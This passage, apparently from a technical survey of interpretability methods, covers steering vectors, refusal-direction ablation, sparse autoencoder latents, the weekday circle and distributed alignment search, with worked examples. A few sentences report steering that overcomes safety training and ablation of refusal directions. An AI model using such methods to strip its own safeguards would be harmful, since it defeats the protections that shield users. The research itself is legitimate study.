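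Successful steering doesn't show that a vector is the model's only direction for a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22 per cent of its pretraining, and these vectors could still steer the finished model. Their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the early and late vectors are far more alike than chance would predict, but they still point in quite different directions.

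*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested whether vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduce sycophancy. The best of these reduced it 68 per cent as much as a CAA vector in a Gemma model and 98 per cent as much in a Qwen model. The role vectors had low cosine similarity with the CAA vector, though both kinds may still work through the same mechanism in later layers. The result supports the claim that each vector can control sycophancy, but it is not evidence that either is *the* sycophancy direction.

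### Concepts whose examples form several clusters

An average direction can also fit none of the examples well. Suppose the negative examples form two equally large clusters, centred on (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the matching positive clusters are centred on (0, 4) and (14, 0). The first cluster needs a shift of (0, 4) and the second a shift of (4, 0). Difference in means gives (2, 2), which leaves both about 2.8 units from their targets. If the two shifts were opposite, the average would be zero.

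Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, trace the problem to an assumption. Moving every point by the same vector is the most economical way to turn one normal distribution into another only if the two have the same spread and shape. Their method, CHaRS, instead divides the positive and negative activations into clusters and matches clusters whose centres are close together. It then applies a mixture of shifts:

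x′ = x + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(x)(bⱼ − aᵢ)

Here *aᵢ* is the centre of a negative cluster, *bⱼ* is the centre of a positive one, and the weights *wᵢⱼ*(*x*) sum to one. The weights are larger for clusters near *x*, so in the example an input near (0, 0) would receive a shift close to (0, 4).

In models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, CHaRS was more effective than standard steering at overcoming safety training and reducing toxic text. These results are better evidence for clusters than plots of the activations, because the clustering algorithm (*k*-means) finds as many clusters as the researcher requests in any data. CHaRS assumes that nearby clusters correspond, and each cluster must contain enough examples to give a stable centre. CHaRS uses several directions rather than one, so if it succeeds where difference in means fails, the researcher should report those directions and the rule for combining them.

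### Ablation at one layer or at all layers

Projecting a direction out of the residual stream at one layer removes it only at that point, and later layers can write it again. Projecting it out after every layer also removes whatever they write back. Ablation at one layer therefore tests whether the output depends on the direction there, while ablation at all layers tests whether the model can produce the behaviour without using the direction anywhere. However, ablation at all layers may also remove unrelated information that the direction carries at other layers.

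In the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could read the contrast between harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8, but ablating it there lowered the refusal margin by only 0.10. Ablating it at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10. Ablating layers 8 to 15 together, each with its own direction, lowered it by 6.01. Perhaps later layers compensate when only one early layer is ablated. However, layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so the joint result doesn't establish this.

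### Restoring the original scalar

Foo and Lee also tested whether the loss of one number explained the effect at layer 16. They recorded each prompt's projection onto the direction, a = x·r, at the last token position, ablated the direction, and then added *ar* back. This restored 95 per cent of the lost margin on average, while a control with a random direction restored none.

If the ablation were a plain projection at a single position, restoring the reading would always give full recovery, because x − (x·r)r + ar is just *x*. In the worked example, adding 2.6*r* to (1.44, −1.08, 2) gives back (3, 1, 2). Foo and Lee's test is more informative for two reasons. First, their ablation also rescales the result to the original norm, which turns (1.44, −1.08, 2) into about (2.00, −1.50, 2.78), so restoring the reading gives (3.56, 0.58, 2.78) rather than *x*. Second, they ablated every token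 position but restored the last position's reading at all of them. Since recovery was still high, the ablation's effect is unlikely to have come from the rescaling or from the loss of the earlier positions' own readings.

The test is more demanding if the researcher restores the reading from a different input, which makes it an interchange intervention. Foo and Lee did something close to this when they added the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests to the activations for harmless ones. This raised the refusal margin by 7.24, while adding random directions lowered it by 0.24.

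## Using sparse autoencoder latents, singly and in sets

A researcher has to know which property to look for before estimating a direction from contrasting inputs. Researchers train an SAE on activations from ordinary text, without labelled examples, and only afterwards work out what each of its latents responds to. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries of about 16,000 latents per layer. Much of the disagreement about SAEs concerns how to choose among the latents.

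### Encoding, decoding and editing

Given an activation vector *x*, the encoder computes an activation *zᵢ* for each latent, and the decoder uses these to reconstruct *x*:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here *dᵢ* is the decoder direction of latent *i*, and the function σ sets most activations to zero. In Gemma Scope, σ keeps a number only if it reaches the latent's own threshold. In a TopK SAE, it keeps the *k* largest numbers. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises in Gemma Scope as

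‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The reconstruction is imperfect, so it leaves an error, e = x − x̂. A researcher who passed only the edited reconstruction to the next layer would delete this error too, and would disturb the model even without changing any latent. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore add the error back. If they change the activation of latent *i* from *zᵢ* to *zᵢ′*, every other term cancels:

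x′ = x̂(z′) + e = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

Ablation sets *zᵢ′* to zero. Clamping sets it to a fixed value, whatever the encoder computed.

An ablation of this kind can leave part of a feature behind. Some SAEs penalise the size of the activations instead of the number of active latents, which makes the activations too small. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained one on a toy model and then readjusted its activations for the best reconstruction, which raised them by 22.5 per cent on average. If an activation should be 5 but the encoder gives 4, ablating the latent subtracts only 4*dᵢ*. The remaining *dᵢ* is part of the error, so it stays in the stream.

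### A latent and its decoder direction

Suppose latent 1 writes along (1, 0) and latent 2 writes along (0.6, 0.8). On some input, latent 1 is inactive and latent 2 has an activation of 5. With no bias and no error, x = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

This vector has a component of 3 along latent 1's decoder direction, although latent 1 contributed nothing to it. The encoder can still distinguish the two latents because it can use a different direction to compute latent 1's activation. For example, the encoder vector (1, −0.75) is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), so its dot product with this vector is 3 − 3 = 0.

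| Operation on (3, 4) | Latent 1 (inactive) | Latent 2 (activation 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the latent | (3, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Project out its decoder direction | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Clamp the latent to 2 | (5, 4) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Add 2 × its decoder direction | (5, 4) | (4.2, 5.6) |

Ablating latent 1 changes nothing because it is inactive. Projecting out its direction removes 3 units that latent 2 contributed and reduces the component along latent 2's direction from 5 to 3.2. The two operations agree for latent 2 only because no other latent is active. Clamping and addition also differ when the latent is already active. Clamping latent 2 to 2 weakens it, while adding its direction strengthens it.

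Many "SAE steering" experiments add a multiple of a latent's decoder direction at every position without using the encoder. Their unit of intervention is a direction, and the SAE is only the method used to estimate it. The unit is a latent only if the edit depends on the latent's activation, as it does when an experiment ablates the latent, clamps it, or doubles its activation wherever it is active.

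### Feature splitting and absorption

SAEs often divide a broad concept among several similar but narrower latents, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a dictionary might contain separate latents for grief, homesickness and disappointment instead of one for sadness. Ablating only the grief latent would then leave most of the concept of sadness in place.

Absorption is harder to notice. Bal reports that Chanin and colleagues found latents in SAEs for real language models that appear to represent one concept but are inactive on some inputs where the concept is plainly present. A more specific latent activates on those inputs instead. This happens when concepts form a hierarchy, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE doesn't eliminate it.

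This happens because training penalises active latents. Suppose every mention of an animal adds (1, 0) to the residual stream, and mentions of dogs also add (0, 1). A mention of a dog then adds (1, 1) in total. An SAE whose "animal" and "dog" latents write along the two original directions needs both latents to reconstruct this sum. If the "dog" latent writes along (1, 1) instead, it can reconstruct the sum alone, and the penalty is smaller. Training therefore favours an "animal" latent that is active for cats and horses but not for dogs.

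Ablating that "animal" latent would remove the information from sentences about cats but leave it in sentences about dogs. An experiment that tested only cats would look like a complete success. The latent's label wouldn't reveal the problem either, because labels usually come from texts that strongly activate the latent, and those texts don't include the exceptions. A difference-in-means vector estimated from sentences about all kinds of animals, including dogs, doesn't have this particular gap.

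### Input features and output features

A label based on the texts that activate a latent describes what the encoder detects, but steering depends on what the decoder writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call a latent an input feature if it mainly captures patterns in the input, and an output feature if it has an understandable effect on what the model generates.

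Both measurements use the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction favours most. These tokens are found with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to a vector from an earlier layer. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among the 20.

For the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. They take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and combine its probability *p* with its rank *r* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens:

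P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the latent amplified − P without it

A score near 1 means that amplifying the latent makes the model almost certain to produce one of the latent's own tokens.

A latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and the tokens it most promoted were forms of "hair". Amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

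Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that accompany their main token. For example, one latent for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled how often the latents' favoured tokens appeared in steered text, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 per text of up to 20 tokens. Random subsets of the same size gave no such improvement. However, this test counts the same 20 favoured tokens that define the output score, so a strong relationship between the score and the count is unsurprising.

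In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language-model agent to describe separately what activates a latent and what the latent promotes when amplified. Among 215 latents with well-supported descriptions of both, the two meanings matched for only 29 per cent, differed but were related for 64 per cent, and had no clear connection for 7 per cent. One of the related cases was a latent that responded to tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu. In one of the unconnected cases, the latent responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

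### SAE latents on AxBench

AxBench, the benchmark that provided the comparison of direction estimators, also tested SAE latents. Wu and colleagues took the 500 concepts for each of the four sites from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with its own latent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for the concept (*c*), relevance (*i*) and fluency (*f*):

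score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. A latent therefore scores 0 if it inserts the concept but makes the text unreadable.

Averaged over the four sites, SAE latents scored 0.165 for steering, compared with 0.239 for difference in means and 0.894 for describing the concept in the prompt. Difference in means beat the SAE latent on 59 per cent of concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

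For each concept, Wu and colleagues also tried a different latent, the one whose activations best separated labelled examples. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell to 0.157. One would expect this if the latents that best detect a concept are mostly input features.

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B, with and without a minimum output score. They took the other methods' scores from AxBench.

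| Method | Source of score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent, no filter | rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latent, output score ≥ 0.001 | rerun | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE latent, output score ≥ 0.01 | rerun | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE latent, output score ≥ 0.1 | rerun | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

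Arad and colleagues conclude that well-chosen latents are competitive with supervised methods. At layer 20, filtering raised the SAE score above that of difference in means and close to that of ReFT-r1, a vector trained on labelled examples. At layer 31, the filtered latents scored higher than both.

### What the filter changes

Part of the improvement came before any filtering. At layer 20, the SAE score rose from 0.191 in AxBench to 0.293 in the unfiltered rerun, 29 per cent of the total gain. At layer 31, the share was 75 per cent. Arad and colleagues used a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), their own sample of instructions and a different edit. AxBench adds the decoder direction to the original activation, while the formula in Arad and colleagues' paper replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction and leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error. If the new judge was more lenient,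 difference in means and ReFT-r1 would have scored higher under it too, but their scores still come from the old judge.

Filtering also changes which concepts are tested, because each concept is paired with one latent and is dropped if that latent is. Suppose a method scores 1 on four concepts and 0 on six, for an average of 0.4. Dropping five of the failures raises the average to 0.8, although the method is no better at steering any concept. The 0.546 is an average over the concepts that remain, while the 0.322 and 0.630 are averages over all 500. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remain at each threshold, but in their earlier random sample a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of latents. At layer 20, the score falls from 0.373 to 0.338 as the threshold rises, which may be noise from having few concepts left.

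The remaining concepts may well be easier for every method. A high output score requires a latent to promote particular words, and a concept expressed by particular words, such as "hair", is probably easier to insert into a response than an abstract one. A fair comparison would rescore difference in means and ReFT-r1 on the same remaining concepts with the same judge. Without that comparison, the rerun supports the claim that the output score helps identify latents that steer well, but it doesn't show that an SAE would beat difference in means on a concept the researcher chose in advance.

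Liu, Li and colleagues accounted for the number of concepts remaining after filtering. On the 500 AxBench concepts for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, they plotted the average score against the share of concepts kept and measured the area under the curve. Their own filter, in which a language model reads both descriptions of each latent, gave an area 23 per cent larger than no filter and 31 per cent larger than the output-score filter. Filtering by output score therefore did about 6 per cent worse than not filtering. This was one layer of a smaller model, so it doesn't refute the results on the 9B model, but it is a reason to doubt that they generalise.

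Jørgensen and Hansen instead changed the latents' labels. They matched user tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", with latents that were active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag. They then clamped each latent in Gemma 2 9B at a separately tuned strength. On several forums, the scores were about the same as the roughly 0.6 that AxBench reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning.

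Here, too, the concepts were different. Scores for prompting also rose, which suggests that forum tags are easier targets than the original labels. But that can't explain everything, because latents scored nearly as well as prompting on concept presence alone, where there had been a clear gap with the original labels. Poor labels therefore probably account for some of the low SAE scores in AxBench. Adding an output-score filter helped only modestly, so latents chosen only by their activations can steer well if the labels are good.

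### Choosing latents from contrasting examples

To find latents for a particular concept, a researcher can compare SAE activations on inputs with and without that concept. The most active latents are often useless for this because they respond to punctuation or to general features of the text. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, listed the most active latents at the end of a prompt with and without an instruction, then discarded any that appeared on both lists. For an instruction to write in lower case, this reduced five latents to two.

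The labels of those two latents had no obvious connection to lower case, yet steering with either one made Gemma 2 9B follow the rule in 91 to 92 per cent of responses, compared with 96 per cent for a difference-in-means vector. For an instruction to answer in JSON, Xie found three latents whose labels all mentioned JSON. Steering with these worked in 44, 26 and 0 per cent of responses, compared with 98 per cent for difference in means. But on mathematics problems, a single latent did better than difference in means when Xie reduced the steering strength after each generated token to prevent repetition.

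Comparing activations can fail for a more basic reason. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the example of two coordinates that always have the same value in ordinary text, while the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it by itself has no effect. Activations on ordinary text can't show which of the two affects the output, however much text is used.

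Attribution patching can provide the missing information, because it estimates effects from gradients. Let *gₜ* be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the stream at token position *t*. It describes how the measure would respond to a small change there. To a first approximation, the effect of changing latent *i* is

Σₜ (zᵢₜ′ − zᵢₜ)(dᵢ·gₜ)

One backward pass gives the gradients at every position, which can be used to estimate the effect of ablating each latent in the dictionary. Guo and colleagues compared these estimates with real ablations of single latents in four models, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. Where the ablation had an effect, the gradient estimate predicted its sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with only 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe. The probe scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing partly because it read only the last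 token position. If a latent was inactive there, the probe predicted no effect, which counted as wrong.

Guo and colleagues also selected sets of up to ten latents by estimated effect. In every combination of model and task, ablating these sets changed the output on new prompts more than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. The estimates work best for small changes; when the researchers steered with five times a latent's maximum activation, the real effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half. A large effect on the right answer's probability also doesn't establish that a latent represents the intended concept, so the method is better suited to finding candidate latents than to identifying what they represent.

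### Sets of latents and their neighbours

Because a concept can be split across several latents, it may help to use several at once. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses two baselines for choosing them. The simpler one averages each latent's activation separately over positive and negative examples and keeps the latents whose averages differ most, in either direction. The other divides the size of each difference by the sum of the latent's variances on the two sets, which favours latents that differ consistently.

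The SAE equations show how the simple method relates to difference in means. Write Δzᵢ for the difference in the average activation of latent *i*, and Δe for the difference in the average error. Then

mean(x⁺) − mean(x⁻) = Δz₁d₁ + Δz₂d₂ + … + Δzₘdₘ + Δe

Selecting latents removes terms from the difference-in-means vector. This helps if the discarded terms reflect accidental differences between the examples, such as topic or length, but hurts if they contain part of the concept, including any part left in the SAE's reconstruction error, Δe. When the researcher steers with the sum of the remaining terms at every position, the unit of intervention is again a single direction.

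Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four ways of selecting latents on three tasks in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. All four beat contrastive activation addition, which uses the full difference in means, in five of the six combinations of task and model. In the sixth, where Gemma had to handle conflicting information, the full difference did best, by a small margin. These results are more favourable to SAEs than AxBench's, perhaps because AxBench used one latent per concept and relied on its label, whereas Liu, Wang and Zou used labelled examples to choose many latents.

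As the set grew from 100 to 1,500 latents, success rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. The researchers also built sets from the top 50 latents and another 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of these sets did better than the top 100, so the top 100 left out useful latents.

Many of the missed latents may result from splitting, with decoder directions close to those of high-ranking latents. A method called NIFS therefore adds the nearest neighbours of the top latents, giving less weight to those whose directions are further away. It improved the average success rate in all 24 comparisons, but the gains ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 percentage points. The largest was in reducing toxic text from Llama 2, where the success rate rose from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent.

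A latent's neighbours also affect how strongly it must be steered. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (*Look Before You Steer*, 2026) searched for the smallest multiple of each decoder direction that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents with many close neighbours tended to need smaller multiples. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between neighbour density and required strength was −0.55 across 73 latents. The correlation was weaker in Gemma 2 2B at the same layer (−0.29) and in Llama 3.1 8B (about −0.2).

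The likely reason is that decoder directions overlap. If two have a cosine similarity of *c*, adding α times one also moves the stream by *c*α along the other, and neighbouring latents often contribute to the same behaviour. Khan and colleagues studied only refusal and didn't measure side effects, which the same overlap could increase. But their result means that testing all latents at one fixed strength will favour those with many close neighbours. AxBench avoided this by choosing the strength separately for each concept.

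### Geometric matches that are never active

Researchers often check an SAE by comparing its decoder directions with known feature directions. If the cosine similarity is high enough, they count the feature as recovered. This comparison doesn't test the encoder, so it can't show that the latent is active when the feature is present.

Bal tested this in a toy network that represented 22 artificial features, with known directions, in eight dimensions. Bal trained two SAEs and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with the best-matching latent was at least 0.90. The better SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matching latents, both with cosine similarities above 0.999, were inactive on all 500 inputs that contained only the matching feature. The worse SAE recovered 18 features, and three of their latents were never active.

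The abstract gives a much higher figure for the worse SAE, 77 per cent, which is 17 of all 22 matched pairs in an earlier run. Most of those pairs appear to have fallen below the 0.90 threshold. Only the later figures, 9 per cent for the better SAE and 17 per cent for the worse one, describe recovered features.

These latents were all inactive because the network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned only one latent for each line. Suppose one feature points along *d*, the other points along −*d*, and the latent's decoder direction is *d*. The latent's absolute cosine similarity with both features is 1, but it is active only for the first because the encoder sets negative values to zero. More training doesn't help, because it only brings the latent closer to the shared line.

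Ablating such a latent had no effect on the second feature, but forcing the latent's activation to a negative value did. In one case, this changed the intended feature 310 times as much as it changed the average of the others. The encoder can't produce a negative activation, so this is steering along the decoder direction rather than a normal use of the latent.

Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using difference-in-means directions for 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven latents was never active at the token position tested. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so being the closest match can be weak evidence that a latent represents a concept.

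Before intervening on a latent, a researcher can encode a batch of inputs that contain the concept and count how often the latent is active. If it is never active on these inputs, ablating it can't show whether the behaviour depends on the concept, though its decoder direction may still be useful for steering.

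## Using a multidimensional subspace

A single direction suits a property that a text can have more or less of, such as toxicity. It suits the days of the week less well, because they form a cycle in which Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in order around a circle, and do the same for the months. A circle spans two dimensions, so the unit of intervention has to be a plane.

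### Moving around the weekday circle

Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, with Monday at angle 0 and each later day a seventh of a turn (51.4 degrees) after the previous one. Monday is then at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). A researcher who wants to move the day forward by two could subtract Monday's position from Wednesday's and use the result, (−1.22, 0.97), as a steering vector.

Adding this vector to Monday gives Wednesday, but adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−2.12, 1.41). This point is at 146 degrees and 2.5 times the radius. The nearest day is still Thursday, at 154 degrees, although the result should have been Saturday, at 257 degrees.

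| Start | Intended result | Position after adding the vector | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Wednesday | 103°, radius 1.0 | Wednesday |
| Tuesday | Thursday | 109°, radius 1.9 | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | Friday | 127°, radius 2.4 | Wednesday |
| Thursday | Saturday | 146°, radius 2.5 | Thursday |
| Friday | Sunday | 166°, radius 2.2 | Thursday |
| Saturday | Monday | 180°, radius 1.4 | Thursday or Friday (tie) |
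| Sunday | Tuesday | 162°, radius 0.6 | Thursday |

Averaging over all seven days doesn't help. The seven correct shifts sum to zero, so the difference-in-means vector for "two days later" is the zero vector. What does work is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn (θ = 102.9°):

(x, y) → (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

This moves every day correctly, but it needs both coordinates, as does ablation. Tuesday and Sunday both have a coordinate of 0.62 along Monday's direction. If a researcher projects that direction out, the two days can still be distinguished by the other coordinate, which is 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday. A researcher could instead use a separate steering vector for each of the 42 ordered pairs of days, but those vectors together span the same plane.

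### Features that don't split into parts

Two coordinates may belong to two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds that each have their own axis might be an example of the second. The weekday circle doesn't split in either way. If a day's first coordinate is 0.62, its second must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two aren't independent. Most days also have non-zero values on both coordinates.

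Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature *f* comes to splitting. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts, *a* and *b*, over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information is zero when the parts are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around some line. Many points would fit into such a band if one part were zero whenever the other was active. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

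To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those containing circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two indices combined. An SAE tends to split a circle among many latents. They found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

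### Whether models use the circle

The indices describe how activations are distributed, so they can't show that a model uses the circle. To test whether it does, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a linear probe to find the circle among the top five principal components at the day's token, moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and set everything else in the vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector did.

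Two coordinates are therefore enough to represent the day. The experiment doesn't test whether they are necessary, because it averaged away any other copies of the information.

It also does not show that the model finds the answer by rotating. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead uses ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18, but a circle of answers appears at that token only in layers 22 to 25. When they copied the value of the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The circle stores the month in the question, but the addition takes place in a different subspace.

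Positions between two days of the week may not mean anything. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer on the way. Steering in a straight line instead made the answer jump between non-adjacent days. The curve also kept outputs closer to the model's normal ones, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.93 for the straight line.

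Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the experiment at layer 2 of the same model, and the answers changed in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly in between. They also tested whether the gaps encode the time of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested after finding that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

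These results support using the plane to select one of the seven days, but not to set a value between them. Gupta and colleagues also found that the preceding text shifts the positions of all seven days together. Adding the difference between two days' average positions preserves this shift, while setting a fixed position overwrites it.

### Distributed alignment search

Engels and colleagues knew that they were looking for a circle. A researcher who doesn't know the shape of a representation can learn the subspace from a hypothesis about what its contents do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. One of their tasks gives a network four objects and asks whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being equal or unequal.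 DAS then works as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a high-level causal model. Here *L* records whether the first two objects are equal, *R* records whether the last two are, and the output is "true" if *L* = *R*.
2. Pair each base input with a source input, and use the causal model to work out what should happen if one variable took its value from the source. For the base (A, A, B, B), both variables are true and so is the output. For the source (A, B, C, C), *L* is false. Copying *L* into the base should therefore change its output to "false".
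3. Choose a site with activation vectors of length *d* and a subspace dimension *k*. Start with a random *d* × *k* matrix *P* whose columns are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
4. Run the network on both inputs, and replace the base's activation vector *h* with

   h′ = h + PPᵀ(h_source − h)

5. Keep the network's weights fixed and adjust *P* by gradient descent to minimise

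   −mean[ log p(output predicted by the causal model | base input, with h′ in place of h) ]

6. On new pairs, compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of pairs for which the network's output after the edit matches the causal model's.

The matrix PPᵀ projects the difference between the two activation vectors onto the subspace, so the part of the activation outside the subspace keeps its original value. With *k* = 1, this is the interchange along a single direction. Rotating the columns of *P* within the subspace leaves PPᵀ unchanged, so the individual columns have no meaning of their own.

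Geiger and colleagues illustrate the edit with a two-neuron network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its activations are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the activations sum to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives activations of (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first input from the second run into the first should produce "true". Copying the first neuron's activation instead gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum of 1.54 is too low. With P = (0.94, 0.34), the edit gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

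In a network with 16 neurons per layer trained on the equality task, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 at the first layer, while the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. DAS also reached 1.00 in the language model BERT, on a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second search split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words. IIA for a relation can therefore be high even when the model stores only the things related. The equality subspace didn't split this way.

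### Choosing the dimension

DAS doesn't determine *k*, so researchers usually try several values. Feucht and colleagues tried 1 to 8 dimensions for weekdays and months and 1 to 16 for hours and addition, and the largest usually worked best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this manual search with Boundless DAS, which learns both the rotation and a mask between 0 and 1 for each rotated dimension.

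A successful edit supports a weaker claim when the subspace is larger. When *k* = *d*, PPᵀ leaves every vector unchanged and h′ equals h_source, so the edit replaces the whole activation vector. Success then shows only that the information is somewhere at that site. Intermediate sizes have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the extra dimensions may carry other variables.

A larger subspace also gives the search more freedom. Specifying a *k*-dimensional subspace takes *k*(*d* − *k*) independent numbers, where *d* is the length of the activation vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, *d* = 4,096, so one dimension takes 4,095 numbers and eight take 32,704. DAS can then overfit, or find a subspace that changes the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A researcher should therefore report held-out IIA for every *k* and base the claim on the smallest *k* beyond which held-out IIA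 stops improving.

### DAS and other units on MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared DAS with other ways of locating a variable. Three of the methods start from an existing set of units (the activation vector's coordinates, its principal components, or the latents of a public SAE) and learn a mask that selects which units to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The scores below are IIA percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

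| Variable | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, questions about colours | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the right answer, school science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
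| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS also did best on most variables in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and in GPT-2 small on a task about which of two people receives an object. SAE latents generally did no better than the coordinates. MIB calls these coordinates neurons, though most are coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons of an MLP.

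DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the causal model both to construct units and to select them, while the other methods use it only to learn a mask that selects them. The result therefore shows that a researcher with a specific hypothesis and labelled pairs should prefer DAS to selecting SAE latents, but it is little help to a researcher who has no hypothesis.

A low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. In Gemma, every method scored at chance on the carried 1, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable. Later work found that Llama adds using periodic features, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and this makes their suggestion more plausible.

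### Nonlinear maps

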